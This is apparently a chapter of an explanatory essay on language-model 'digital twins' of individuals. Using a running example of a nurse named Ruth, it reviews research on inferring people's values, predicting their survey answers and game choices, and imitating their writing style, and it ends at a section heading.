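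In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn examples of a person's ratings into a short written description of the values behind them. Another model then used the description to predict how that person would rate other things. The descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the examples and predicted ratings better than demographic facts did. The person can also read and correct them. But accurate predictions don't show that a description has separated someone's wants from their mistakes. A profile of Ruth could list smoking as a want or as a mistake and predict what she does on Fridays equally well.

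Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she decides to call. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. She makes the same move in both cases, but reaches it by different steps. If Alice were a computer program with clearly named variables, a programmer could inspect them to see which explanation was right. Nobody has labelled the variables in a brain, so an engineer with a recording of Alice's brain would first have to work out which activity represented the cards and which represented Bob.

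### When imitation is enough

The theorem is not an obstacle for an engineer who only wants to imitate Ruth. He needs only her policy, which is the same under all four readings, so he never has to choose between them. Her policy is also enough to answer many questions that seem to be about values. A doctor who asks what treatment Ruth would accept is asking what she would say if she were awake, and a good enough imitation could answer that. The doctor needs to know more only if he suspects that her answer would be a mistake, such as a refusal made in panic.

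The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a problem that would remain even if a machine could imitate a person perfectly. In what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*, someone has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He thinks the problem is still wide open, even though it leaves out all the practical difficulties of collecting data.

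He accepts that simple assumptions about error work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts they would work for running a company or designing a city. Greater accuracy doesn't help, because a perfect model of a person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". Anyone who wants a copy of Ruth to choose better than she does must decide which parts of her behaviour to discard, so the split between planner and reward matters most for such a copy.

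Real engineers have a record of how a person behaved in only some situations, and they have to guess the rest of the policy. To do that, an imitator may need to know what the person wants and believes. Suppose Ruth has always bought cigarettes labelled "light". Her receipts don't show whether she chose them for her health or for the taste, so we can't tell from them whether she would switch if she learned that they were no safer than the others. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this kind of problem for AI agents. It treats both what an agent wants and how it thinks the world works as uncertain, and examines which actions remain possible when conditions change.

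### Whether there are settled values to find

All this assumes that Ruth has values for an engineer to find. Some psychologists doubt that people have as many settled preferences as they think, or that they know the reasons for their choices.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't accurately report the reasons for their choices. In one experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had affected them. The result shows that position influenced choices across the group, but not whether it influenced any particular shopper.

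Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called "Telling More Than We Can Know" perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies, but complained that no programme of experiments had followed it. They had developed a method that could show individuals giving reasons for a choice they had not made. In the original experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times in each session, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

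Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Even those who had unlimited time and saw the less similar pairs noticed at most 27% of the switches as they happened. With later reports included, the total for all groups was no more than 26%. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it.

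Most participants who missed the switch then explained a choice they hadn't made. Judges who didn't know which explanations were which rated these explanations no less detailed, emotional or confident than explanations of real choices. Some participants gave reasons that could apply only to the face they hadn't chosen, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile that the woman in the photo they were holding didn't have, so their real preference still had some influence on their explanations.

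Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*. It makes interviews less reliable for anyone building a copy. If Ruth explains that she refuses Saturdays because of her back, she may be sincere but wrong, and a copy that relies on her explanation might expect her to accept a desk job on Saturdays. However, a copy that gave the same mistaken explanation when asked would be imitating her correctly. The experiment used strangers' faces, about which few people have lasting opinions. Ruth would be much less likely to defend a vote to legalise the sale of cigarettes to children if someone swapped her ballot paper.

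The psychologist Nick Chater goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that people have no hidden store of beliefs and desires to consult, and that they improvise their preferences as they need them. He says they stay fairly consistent because each improvisation draws on earlier ones, much as a judge follows precedent. The work Armstrong and Mindermann cite gives his view some support, since the values people report can change with the order of the questions.

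But over years, people are far more stable than these experiments might suggest. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, combined 152 studies that measured the same people's personalities more than once. They used a correlation in which 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Over about seven years, the correlation was 0.54 for people of university age and about 0.74 for people between fifty and seventy. Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley (2016) followed New Zealand adults for three years and found that they also largely kept their relative positions on basic values.

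These studies rely mostly on questionnaires, so they may partly measure how consistently people describe themselves. They also measure broad tendencies, which can stay the same while individual choices vary widely. A woman of fifty-six can be reliably more conscientious than her colleagues and still have no settled preference between two pairs of stockings. Ruth's wish to stop smoking seems closer to a lasting trait like conscientiousness than to a choice of stockings, because she has expressed it for years and tried four times to quit.

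Values can also change in ways that no amount of data would classify. Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a different one. The outsider may have overridden what the machine wanted, freed it to do what it had wanted all along, or changed what it wants. Even the machine's complete program is consistent with all three descriptions. If Ruth took a drug that ended her craving for cigarettes, most people would say it had freed her. If it also ended her interest in the canal, they would be less sure, and a copy of her made the week before couldn't settle the question.

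If Chater is right, an engineer who never finds Ruth's hidden values has missed little, because her earlier choices contain most of what will shape her next one. But in a situation unlike any she has faced, there would be no fact about what she wants until she decides. A copy that decided differently would have mispredicted her choice without being wrong about her values.

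## Experiments on predicting a person's answers and choices

If Ruth's earlier answers contain most of what will shape her next one, a digital twin that has enough of them should predict her answer to a new question. Researchers have tested this by comparing digital twins with several thousand people on questions whose answers the twins had never seen. One well-known result is that the twins are 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Another is that the twins' answers have a correlation of only 0.20 with people's. These results can both be true because they measure different things.

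### Keeping score

For answers on a numerical scale, researchers usually define accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − (average error ÷ range of the scale)

Accuracy runs from 0, for a copy that is always wrong by the full length of the scale, to 1, for a copy that is always right. A machine can get most of the way to 1 without any information about the people it is copying. Suppose people answer by moving a slider between 0 and 1, and their answers spread evenly along it. A machine that leaves the slider at 0.5 for everyone is wrong by between 0 and 0.5, or 0.25 on average, so its accuracy is 0.75. A machine that picks positions at random is wrong by a third on average and scores 0.67.

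Correlation measures how well the copies' answers distinguish one person from another. It is positive if people who answer high tend to have copies that answer high, up to a maximum of 1. It is 0 if the copies' answers give no clue to who will answer high. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation between people that the copies account for, so a correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If both sets of answers follow bell curves, copies with a correlation of 0.2 will correctly identify which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

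A copy can improve on one measure without improving on the other. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that can be applied to Ruth. She rates her feeling of lacking control over her life at 2 out of 7, and a colleague of the same age and background rates hers at 4. Copies built only from their demographic facts both answer 3, so each is wrong by one point. Copies built from much more information answer 3 and 5. Each is still wrong by one point, but their answers now correctly show that the colleague feels less in control than Ruth.

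A prediction with a low correlation is also, at best, only slightly more accurate than guessing the average for everyone. Used as well as possible, a prediction with correlation *r* multiplies the typical error of that guess by √(1 − *r*²). For a correlation of 0.2, that is √0.96, or about 0.98, so the error shrinks by about 2%.

Dividing by the person's own consistency, to get normalised accuracy, raises every score, including that of a machine that guesses.

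In 2015, before language models could help with such predictions, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell used a program to predict people's scores on a personality questionnaire from the Facebook pages they had "liked". The predictions correlated with the scores at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for ratings by the participants' friends. The program needed about ten likes to be more accurate than a work colleague and about 300 to be more accurate than a spouse. It was trained on the likes and scores of tens of thousands of other people and could predict only the traits it was trained on, whereas a language model can try to answer any question that can be put into words.

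### Two hours of interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults and had an AI interview each of them for about two hours. The AI followed a script from an existing project, beginning with the person's life story, and added its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

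To make a copy, the researchers put the transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. They have revised the paper several times, and the latest version, from late 2026, uses Claude Opus 5.5. On the General Social Survey, they counted a copy's answer as right only if it exactly matched the person's, which is stricter than measuring how far off it was.

| What the prediction used | Same answer as the person | Share of retest consistency |
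|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The famous 85% comes from the 2024 version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and refers to copies made from interviews. It belongs in the last column of this table, where a machine that gives everybody the most common answer already gets 75%. A better measure is how far a copy gets from the most common answer's score towards the person's own consistency. The interview copies cover half of that distance, (69.4 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3), the combined copies two-thirds, and copies made from demographic facts alone about a twentieth. So the copies learned a good deal about the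 individuals, though less than "85% as accurate" suggests.

Much of the information taken from the interviews was simple. Even after the researchers removed 27 survey questions that repeated something in the interview script, the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. For instance, a participant who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work.

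The copies needed surprisingly little of the interview. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which preserved three-quarters of the gain over demographic facts. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The copies evidently used the facts people mentioned and gained little from how those people talked.

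Three of the researchers later founded Simile, the company that raised $100 million, and a fourth owns shares in it. The researchers designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but made the later revisions after it was founded. They give other academics access to the survey answers but have not released the interviews publicly, so outsiders can't easily check how much the transcripts revealed about those answers.

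### A public test with new questions

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, introduced the Twin-2K-500 dataset so that anyone could build copies of people and test them. In early 2025 they asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions in four sessions totalling about two and a half hours. The questions covered personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and classic experiments on errors of judgement. The last session repeated the experiments and a set of questions about whether people would buy various products.

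Copies that had never seen the answers to these repeated questions predicted them with an accuracy of 71.7%. The participants matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.7%, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 88%. Random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% after the same division, which makes the 88% much less impressive. The researchers also hadn't compared these copies with ones that knew only demographic facts.

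Peng and 22 other researchers made that comparison by inviting the same panel to take part in 19 new studies and giving each participant's copy the same questions. Altogether, 1,784 people took part. The studies covered subjects such as hiring by algorithm, online privacy, luxury goods and sharing false news. Before they began, the researchers listed the 164 outcomes they would measure. Each copy's prompt contained the person's answers to all 500 or so original questions, about 128,000 characters.

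| What the copy knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the improvement over random answers came from the language model's general knowledge of people. Adding all the information about the individual raised accuracy by 0.014. This was only 0.002 more than the gain from 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. The panel's own consistency of about 0.82 gives some idea of how much further accuracy could improve, although it comes from the earlier questions.

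The correlations are more encouraging, because the full copies distinguished people better than the demographic ones, but they still accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare this to the correlation between height and intelligence. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026, and the abstract of that version, reprinted by The Living Library, also gives an average correlation of 0.20.

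The copies were not much better as substitutes for a survey of the whole group. On average, their mean answer differed from the participants' mean answer by 0.35 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely answers spread). Peng and colleagues calculate that asking just ten people would give an estimate about as good.

### Five ways the copies differ from people

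The researchers found five patterns in the errors. One, which they call *insufficient individuation*, is that copies of different people are too much alike. The copies' answers varied less than the participants' in 154 of the 164 outcomes. With every scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a copy differed from its own person by 0.252 on average, but from a copy of no particular person by only 0.175. The model seems to start from a guess about people in general and adjust it too little for the individual.

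Whether this is a fault depends on what the copies are for. If an engineer knows very little about Ruth's view of hiring algorithms, he should guess close to the average to keep his likely error small. Predictions that minimise error have a spread equal to their correlation with the real answers times the spread of those answers. With a correlation of 0.2, they should vary only a fifth as much as the real answers do. To predict Ruth, the engineer should therefore accept a cautious copy until he has better data. If he wants a thousand copies to stand in for a thousand voters, however, he needs the full range of opinion, and cautious copies will hide the people with unusual views.

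*Stereotyping* means that the copies rely on demographic facts even when they have much more information. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes it as answering as an average woman instead of an individual one. The copies that had 500 answers differed from the demographic copies by only 0.132, about half as much as they differed from the real people. This comparison probably overstates the problem, because people's answers contain slips and moods that no prediction could match, so two predictions from one language model will tend to agree with each other more than either agrees with a person. But the copies with 500 answers were also no more accurate than those with only 14 demographic facts, which also suggests stereotyping.

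*Representation bias* means that some groups get better copies than others. The copies were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. This may be because such people wrote more of the text the language model was trained on.

The *ideological biases* are an odd mixture. Compared with the people they imitated, the copies were more likely to think that people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's health care. They also found targeted advertising less intrusive and were more comfortable with algorithms screening job applicants. Yet when rating the creativity of ideas, they gave an idea a lower score because it came from a human. In the original Twin-2K-500 data, about 45% of participants supported deporting more people who were in the country illegally, but only 26%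 of their copies did.

The last distortion is *hyper-rationality*. Toubia and colleagues asked participants how many African countries belong to the United Nations. About 10% of people gave the correct answer, 54, compared with 98.8% of the copies. In another question, a flu kills 10% of the people who catch it, and a vaccine prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, compared with only 4% of the copies. A copy of Ruth built this way might reproduce her opinions about hospital parking but answer factual questions more accurately than she would.

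The copies made some of the same errors as people, but often for different reasons. People tend to keep whatever option someone has already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The copies showed a strong default effect in a famous published experiment and none in a new one. The language model was presumably trained on descriptions of the famous experiment and its results, so it could reproduce the expected answers. Tests that rely on textbook experiments will therefore make copies look more human than they are.

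Newer models have had mixed success in avoiding these errors. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) built copies from the Twin-2K-500 data with six language models and checked whether they reproduced 16 effects that the experiments measure. Five models each reproduced five to seven effects, and the sixth, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced eleven. Zhang and Ma report refusal rates on the vaccine question for five models, and these are at most 9.4%.

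They also tested copies on survey data from successive stages of the COVID-19 pandemic. Telling the models the date, or what was happening at the time, hardly changed how well they predicted people's answers. The models generally recognised the dates and events but made little use of them in their predictions. A copy of Ruth might therefore correctly identify the year it is meant to represent and still answer as she would have in a different year.

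### How 85% and 0.20 can both be true

Imagine that Ruth and two other nurses, Sam and Joan, rate four statements from 1 to 7. An engineer who knows nothing about any of them makes one copy that gives the average nurse's answers, and uses it for all three.

| Statement | Ruth | Sam | Joan | The copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses should earn more | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Hospital parking costs too much | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
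| I enjoy night shifts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| I would recommend nursing to a friend | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The copy's answers are off by two-thirds of a point on average, on a scale with a range of six, so its accuracy is 0.89. If the engineer compares the copy's four answers with each nurse's four answers, column by column, the correlations are 0.99 for Ruth, 0.92 for Sam and 0.76 for Joan. These are high because nearly all nurses want more pay and few enjoy nights. If he reads across the rows to compare the nurses with each other, the copy can't show him which one likes night shifts most, because it gives the same answer for all three.

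Park and colleagues' 85% is a normalised accuracy, so correctly predicting what the nurses have in common raises it. Peng and colleagues' 0.20 is a correlation across people, which measures only how well the copies predict the differences between them. Park and colleagues' original paper also reported correlations much higher than 0.20, but Peng and colleagues point out that these compared each person's answers with the copy's across many questions, as in the columns of the table.

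Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds of correlation on the same data. Most of the correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. The correlations within each person's set of answers were medium to large. The copies were 68% to 72% accurate, so the same copies can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

Something similar may explain one of the newer results. When Park and colleagues gave copies only demographic facts, the copies' predictions of personality had a correlation of 0.73 with participants' scores, which seems much better than predictions from Facebook likes. But their average error was 0.65 on a five-point scale, exactly what a machine would get by giving everyone the sample's average score. With interviews and surveys, the error fell to 0.47, so those copies had captured something about the individuals.

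The studies also asked different questions, so the scoring method doesn't explain the whole difference. In the revised paper, the combined copies have an estimated correlation of 0.64 with participants on survey questions with ordered answers, such as "agree" to "disagree". The participants' own answers two weeks apart have an estimated correlation of 0.76. The researchers estimated both figures from the attitudes that presumably lie behind the answers. This method tends to give higher figures than correlating the answers directly, but not by enough to explain the gap between 0.20 and 0.64.

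Kinzinger and Hartmann also got a high figure, and they correlated answers across people, as Peng and colleagues had. They made copies of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a 41-year-old survey of German households that covers work, family, spending and time use. On 183 questions that the copies hadn't seen, the best correlation was 0.59 and the best accuracy was 78.8%. With a correlation of 0.59, comparing two people's copies would correctly show which person gave the higher answer about 70% of the time.

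The most likely reason for the gap is that the German questions came from the same survey as the information the copies had. Given that Ruth works full time, lives alone and has no car, her copy can infer a lot about her commuting and spending. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, asked about subjects that the original 500 questions had barely covered. How accurately a copy predicts Ruth's answers therefore depends heavily on how closely the new question relates to something she has already told it, so no single figure can describe the accuracy of digital twins.

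### Better data or better training

People who build these copies often reply that early failures show little about what the method can do. Toubia and colleagues called their results a lower bound. Park and colleagues have since tested whether richer information removes the distortions. They measured eight distortions, some from Peng and colleagues' list and others from earlier work, in copies made from demographic facts and in copies made from both interviews and surveys. The richer information removed about half of the distortion in seven of the eight. The copies' answers varied 87% as much as people's, up from 70% with demographic facts.

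The clearest improvements were less stereotyping and more individuality. The demographic copies agreed with a copy based on no particular person 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. The richer copies agreed with the actual person 73% of the time and with the copy based on no particular person 64% of the time. Accuracy also became more equal between groups. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted levels of education shrank from 6.9 percentage points to 2.7. The remaining gap could be explained without model bias, because those groups differ by 3.5 points in how consistently they repeat their own answers.

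In the five psychology experiments, the richer copies exaggerated the effect of the experimental treatment less than the demographic copies did, but still by a typical factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2. A scientist who used either kind of copy to plan a study would expect a much bigger effect than people show and recruit too few participants to detect the real one.

Training helped more. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and survey answers, including their answers to the questions it would be tested on. Its accuracy on the General Social Survey rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, within about four points of the participants' own consistency. When fine-tuned on demographic facts alone, it reached only 62.2%, so the improvement required detailed information about the individual as well as training.

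But this kind of training only works for questions that many other people have already answered. It would suit a polling company that wants to ask its regular questions less often, but would be less help to a hospital that wanted to know how Ruth would react to a situation nobody had asked about.

To find the source of the problem, Peng and colleagues gave the same 500 answers to a conventional statistical program. For each new question, the program learned from some participants' answers and then predicted everyone else's. Even after it had learned from 650 people, the correlation between its predictions and the remaining participants' answers stayed below 0.29. Most of what makes people differ on these questions therefore probably isn't in the 500 answers, or is there in a form that neither method can use. Some of the variation will also come from people answering inconsistently, which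 no method could predict.

The comparison makes the language model look better than the raw scores do. The statistical program needed training on the answers of about 180 people to match the copies' correlation, while the copies were given nobody's answers to the new questions. That might make the copies useful to a company with a new product and no survey budget, as long as it didn't treat their answers as equivalent to those of its customers.

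The researchers in this study tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several other models, and also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 data. None did better overall than GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning and with its randomness turned off, which reached a correlation of 0.23. Cutting each person's 128,000 characters of answers down to a 13,000-character summary made almost no difference.

More answers of the same kind therefore seem to add little, and relevant ones help most. When Zhang and Ma had copies predict answers to a personality questionnaire, copies given a selection of closely related information did nearly as well as those given all the available information about the person, and occasionally better. Kinzinger and Hartmann ranked their survey questions by how varied people's answers were, and found that three-quarters of the questions gave most of the benefit of the full set. All three of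 their models were also more accurate when given a person's past answers as a raw dialogue than when given a summary written as a life story.

Another possibility is that developers are training their models in a way that makes them worse at imitating people. A language model first learns from text that includes plenty by people who are confused, prejudiced or bad at arithmetic. Developers then train it further to be a helpful and accurate assistant, a stage called *post-training*. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe research by Marcel Binz and colleagues with Psych-201, a large collection of people's choices in psychology experiments. It found that post-training made models from several families behave less like people. Telling an ordinary chat model to play a particular person also did not improve its predictions of individuals.

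This would help to explain why copies give too many correct answers and choose too sensibly. If developers reward a model for giving the right number of African countries, it will tend to give that number even when told to answer as someone who doesn't know it. One remedy is to train models on human choices instead. Binz and colleagues created Centaur by training the open model Llama 3.1 on ten million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than Llama 3.1 had without this training, and also coped with new kinds of task. But when Peng and colleagues used Centaur to build copies, these did worse than copies based on GPT-4.1. They suggest that the reason may be the older model Centaur is built on, or the way they presented the questions to it.

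### Choices with money at stake

In most of these experiments, people say what they think or what they would do. Park and colleagues also had participants play games in which their choices affected their pay. In the dictator game, a player receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Other games tested whether players would trust someone with their money or contribute to a shared pot.

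Participants who played again two weeks later made choices that differed from their earlier ones by 0.21 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Copies made from demographic facts were wrong by 0.27. Copies that also had the two-hour interview and the survey answers were wrong by 0.29, so the extra information did not make them more accurate. A machine that predicted the average choice for everyone would have been wrong by 0.28.

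Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but the model did this by predicting almost the same choice for everybody. The fine-tuned copies also gave away too much, whereas the ordinary copies had kept closer than people do to the choice that earns the most money.

The copies in Toubia and colleagues' study had trouble with shopping, a more familiar kind of choice. Participants and copies saw 40 products at various prices and said whether they would buy them. Like people, the copies bought less as prices rose, but their demand did not rise as it should have when a product was free. The purchases were hypothetical for the people too.

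People may sincerely describe themselves as generous and still behave differently when generosity requires a sacrifice or when nobody is watching. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture the values people express but reveal little about how people depart from those values under pressure. The copy of Ruth that relied on her interview wrongly predicted, from the values she expressed, that she would buy no cigarettes.

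They propose adding records of what people do, and cite earlier research in which a model predicted a person's later behaviour from a log of their everyday computer use. No study described here has combined such records with long interviews and tested the resulting model on choices that cost people money.

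## Experiments on imitating a person's style and conversation

A copy that takes Ruth's place in a conversation has to sound like her, unlike a digital twin that only ticks boxes on a survey. Researchers test such copies either by having a program compare their writing with the real person's or by asking people which of several messages the real person wrote.

### Measuring style

*Stylometry*, the measurement of writing style, grew out of disputes about authorship. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace applied it to *The Federalist*, a set of essays defending the American constitution that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay had published under one pseudonym. Hamilton and Madison had each claimed to have written the same twelve essays. The two men wrote about the same subjects in the same formal prose, so Mosteller and Wallace counted *function words*,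 grammatical words such as "by", "there" and "upon" that writers use whatever the subject. Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every thousand words, and Madison hardly ever did. Mosteller and Wallace concluded from many such differences that Madison had very probably written all twelve.

Writers pay little attention to these words, so an impostor rarely thinks to imitate them. Suppose nurses write "just" six times per thousand words on average, and typically differ from that average by three. Ruth writes it twelve times, two typical differences above the average. A copy that writes it seven times is only a third of a typical difference above, which is too close to the average. A program can make the same comparison for hundreds of features, including sentence length, the order of nouns and verbs, punctuation and misspellings, and combine the gaps into a single distance between the copy's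 style and Ruth's.

Two other tests come from forensic linguistics. *Authorship attribution* means picking the most likely author of a text from a list of candidates, and *authorship verification* means deciding whether one person wrote two texts. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks for both tasks on e-mails, news articles, blogs and forum posts by 400 people. The verification networks were right 88% to 91% of the time when tested on people's real writing.

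### A philosopher and his imitators

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) describes an early test with human judges. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had written a great deal and whose readers knew his views well. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions and kept four of the model's answers to each. Then 425 participants tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

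The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time; the researchers had predicted 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs were right 48% of the time. Ordinary participants, who only had to say which answer came from a real philosopher, scored close to 20%.

The experts had to pick Dennett's answer from five, which is harder than picking it from two. They chose his answer 51% of the time and each machine answer about 12% of the time on average. If that ratio held with only two answers, they would choose Dennett's about 80% of the time (51 ÷ 63).

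The result also depends on how the researchers selected the machine's answers. They discarded some for being the wrong length, which made the copy harder to spot because judges couldn't use length as a clue. But they did not pick the best of what remained. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* reports that, for two of the ten questions, one of the machine's answers got more votes than Dennett's own. Somebody who knew his work could therefore have made the copy much more convincing by choosing among its answers. A student ghost-writing an essay can choose in this way, but nobody does so when a copy answers messages by itself.

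Dennett thought most of the machine's answers were pretty good and a few were nonsense, and he was willing to endorse the best ones. His judgement was informal, and he already knew which answers were his. The researchers stress that this was not a Turing test, because nobody could ask the model a follow-up question.

### Novelists and bloggers

Two 2025 studies of style seemed to contradict each other. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found that a language model could imitate famous authors better than trained writers could. Wang and colleagues found that language models still struggled to imitate ordinary people.

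Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Three language models did the same task. Both the writers and the models were given twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen. Readers then saw a passage by the real author and chose the imitation that better captured the style. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who did not judge their own work, and the general readers were 516 college graduates.

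When the models were given only a prompt, the experts strongly preferred the human imitations and the general readers had no preference. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of thirty living authors. After fine-tuning, the experts chose the machine's passage about 74% of the time and the general readers about 80%.

The experts chose the machine's passage about three times as often as the writer's. The abstract gives this preference as an odds ratio of 8.16, which is the odds of choosing the machine's passage (74 to 26) divided by the odds of choosing the writer's (26 to 74). It does not mean that they chose the machine's eight times as often. The corresponding odds ratio for prompting, 0.16, means that they chose the machine's passage about 29% of the time.

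Wang and colleagues gave each model five samples of an ordinary person's writing and a summary of another text by that person. The model had to write the full text in the person's style, and the verification programs compared its attempt with the original. As a check, the researchers also ran some of the models without samples. The table shows how often the programs wrongly accepted the imitation as the person's own work, across the four models tested both ways.

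| Kind of writing | Without samples | With five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| E-mails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Forum posts | 49–57% | 56–66% |
| Blog posts | 8–10% | 17–21% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can approximate a person's style in news and e-mail but not in blogs and forums. The middle column casts doubt on the claim about news and e-mail. A model given no samples of a journalist's writing still passed as that journalist 93% of the time, so passing can't have required much imitation. Each imitation was written from a summary of the original, so the two shared a subject, and the programs judging them were probably responding to that. Adding samples raised the pass rate by about eleven percentage points for e-mails and seven to eleven for blogs, so the models may have learned about as much from a blogger's samples as from an office worker's.

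Another of their measures, which compared counts of words, punctuation and other features, gives a different picture of the blogs. Imitations of a blogger were closer to that blogger's style than to any other blogger's in 83% of cases, compared with 82% for the bloggers' real posts. This result and the earlier one can both be right, because a poor imitation of a blogger may still be closer to that blogger's style than to anyone else's.

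Giving the models ten samples instead of two made hardly any difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the text to be written made the results worse, and cut the attribution score for e-mails from 69% to 36%. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on a single topic show less of a person's range. If so, the same problem could affect copies that rely on retrieval, which also look for passages close in meaning to the current conversation.

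The two studies largely agree about prompting. Chakrabarty's expert readers rejected the prompted imitations of novelists, and software for detecting AI writing caught 97% of them. In the study by Wang and colleagues, another detector classified only 17% of GPT-4o's e-mails as human, and fewer than 1% of its other texts. Once the model imitating novelists had been fine-tuned, the first detector caught only 3% of its imitations. Fine-tuning had removed many of the model's own habits, especially its clichés, which a list of instructions seldom removes.

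Fine-tuning needs text, however, and novelists have plenty. The prices that Chakrabarty and colleagues report imply that the smallest set of complete works was about 0.9 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and the largest about 11 million. Even the smallest was hundreds of times longer than Wang's five samples. The size of the set made no difference to readers' preferences, but that comparison doesn't show how the method would work with a few thousand words. The models had also probably been trained on many of these novels, along with reviews and essays about them, but they won't have been trained on anything by Ruth.

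Some ordinary people do leave as much text as a novelist. One volunteer gave Guo and colleagues ten years of private messages, about 1.2 million tokens, but the models fine-tuned on them still failed to convince the volunteer's friends. This may be partly because the language model was much smaller than GPT-4o. The friends also had a harder task than Chakrabarty's readers, who only chose the better of two imitations of a writer such as Atwood. The friends had to tell the imitations from the volunteer's real replies, as the Dennett experts did with Dennett's.

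Readers' opinions about quality are even less relevant to whether a copy could pass for a specific person. Chakrabarty's experts judged the fine-tuned passages better written 58% of the time, and the general readers did so 70% of the time. If a copy of Ruth wrote better than she does, the improvement might please a reader but also keep her sister from believing it was Ruth.

How well an imitation works also depends on who is being imitated. Across the thirty novelists, the machine typically won 83% of comparisons on style, but for a quarter of the novelists it won 70% or fewer. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) treats this as a forensic problem and looks for the properties that make some authors' styles hard to imitate. An average over many authors could falsely reassure someone whose style is easy to fake.

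### What people say and how they say it

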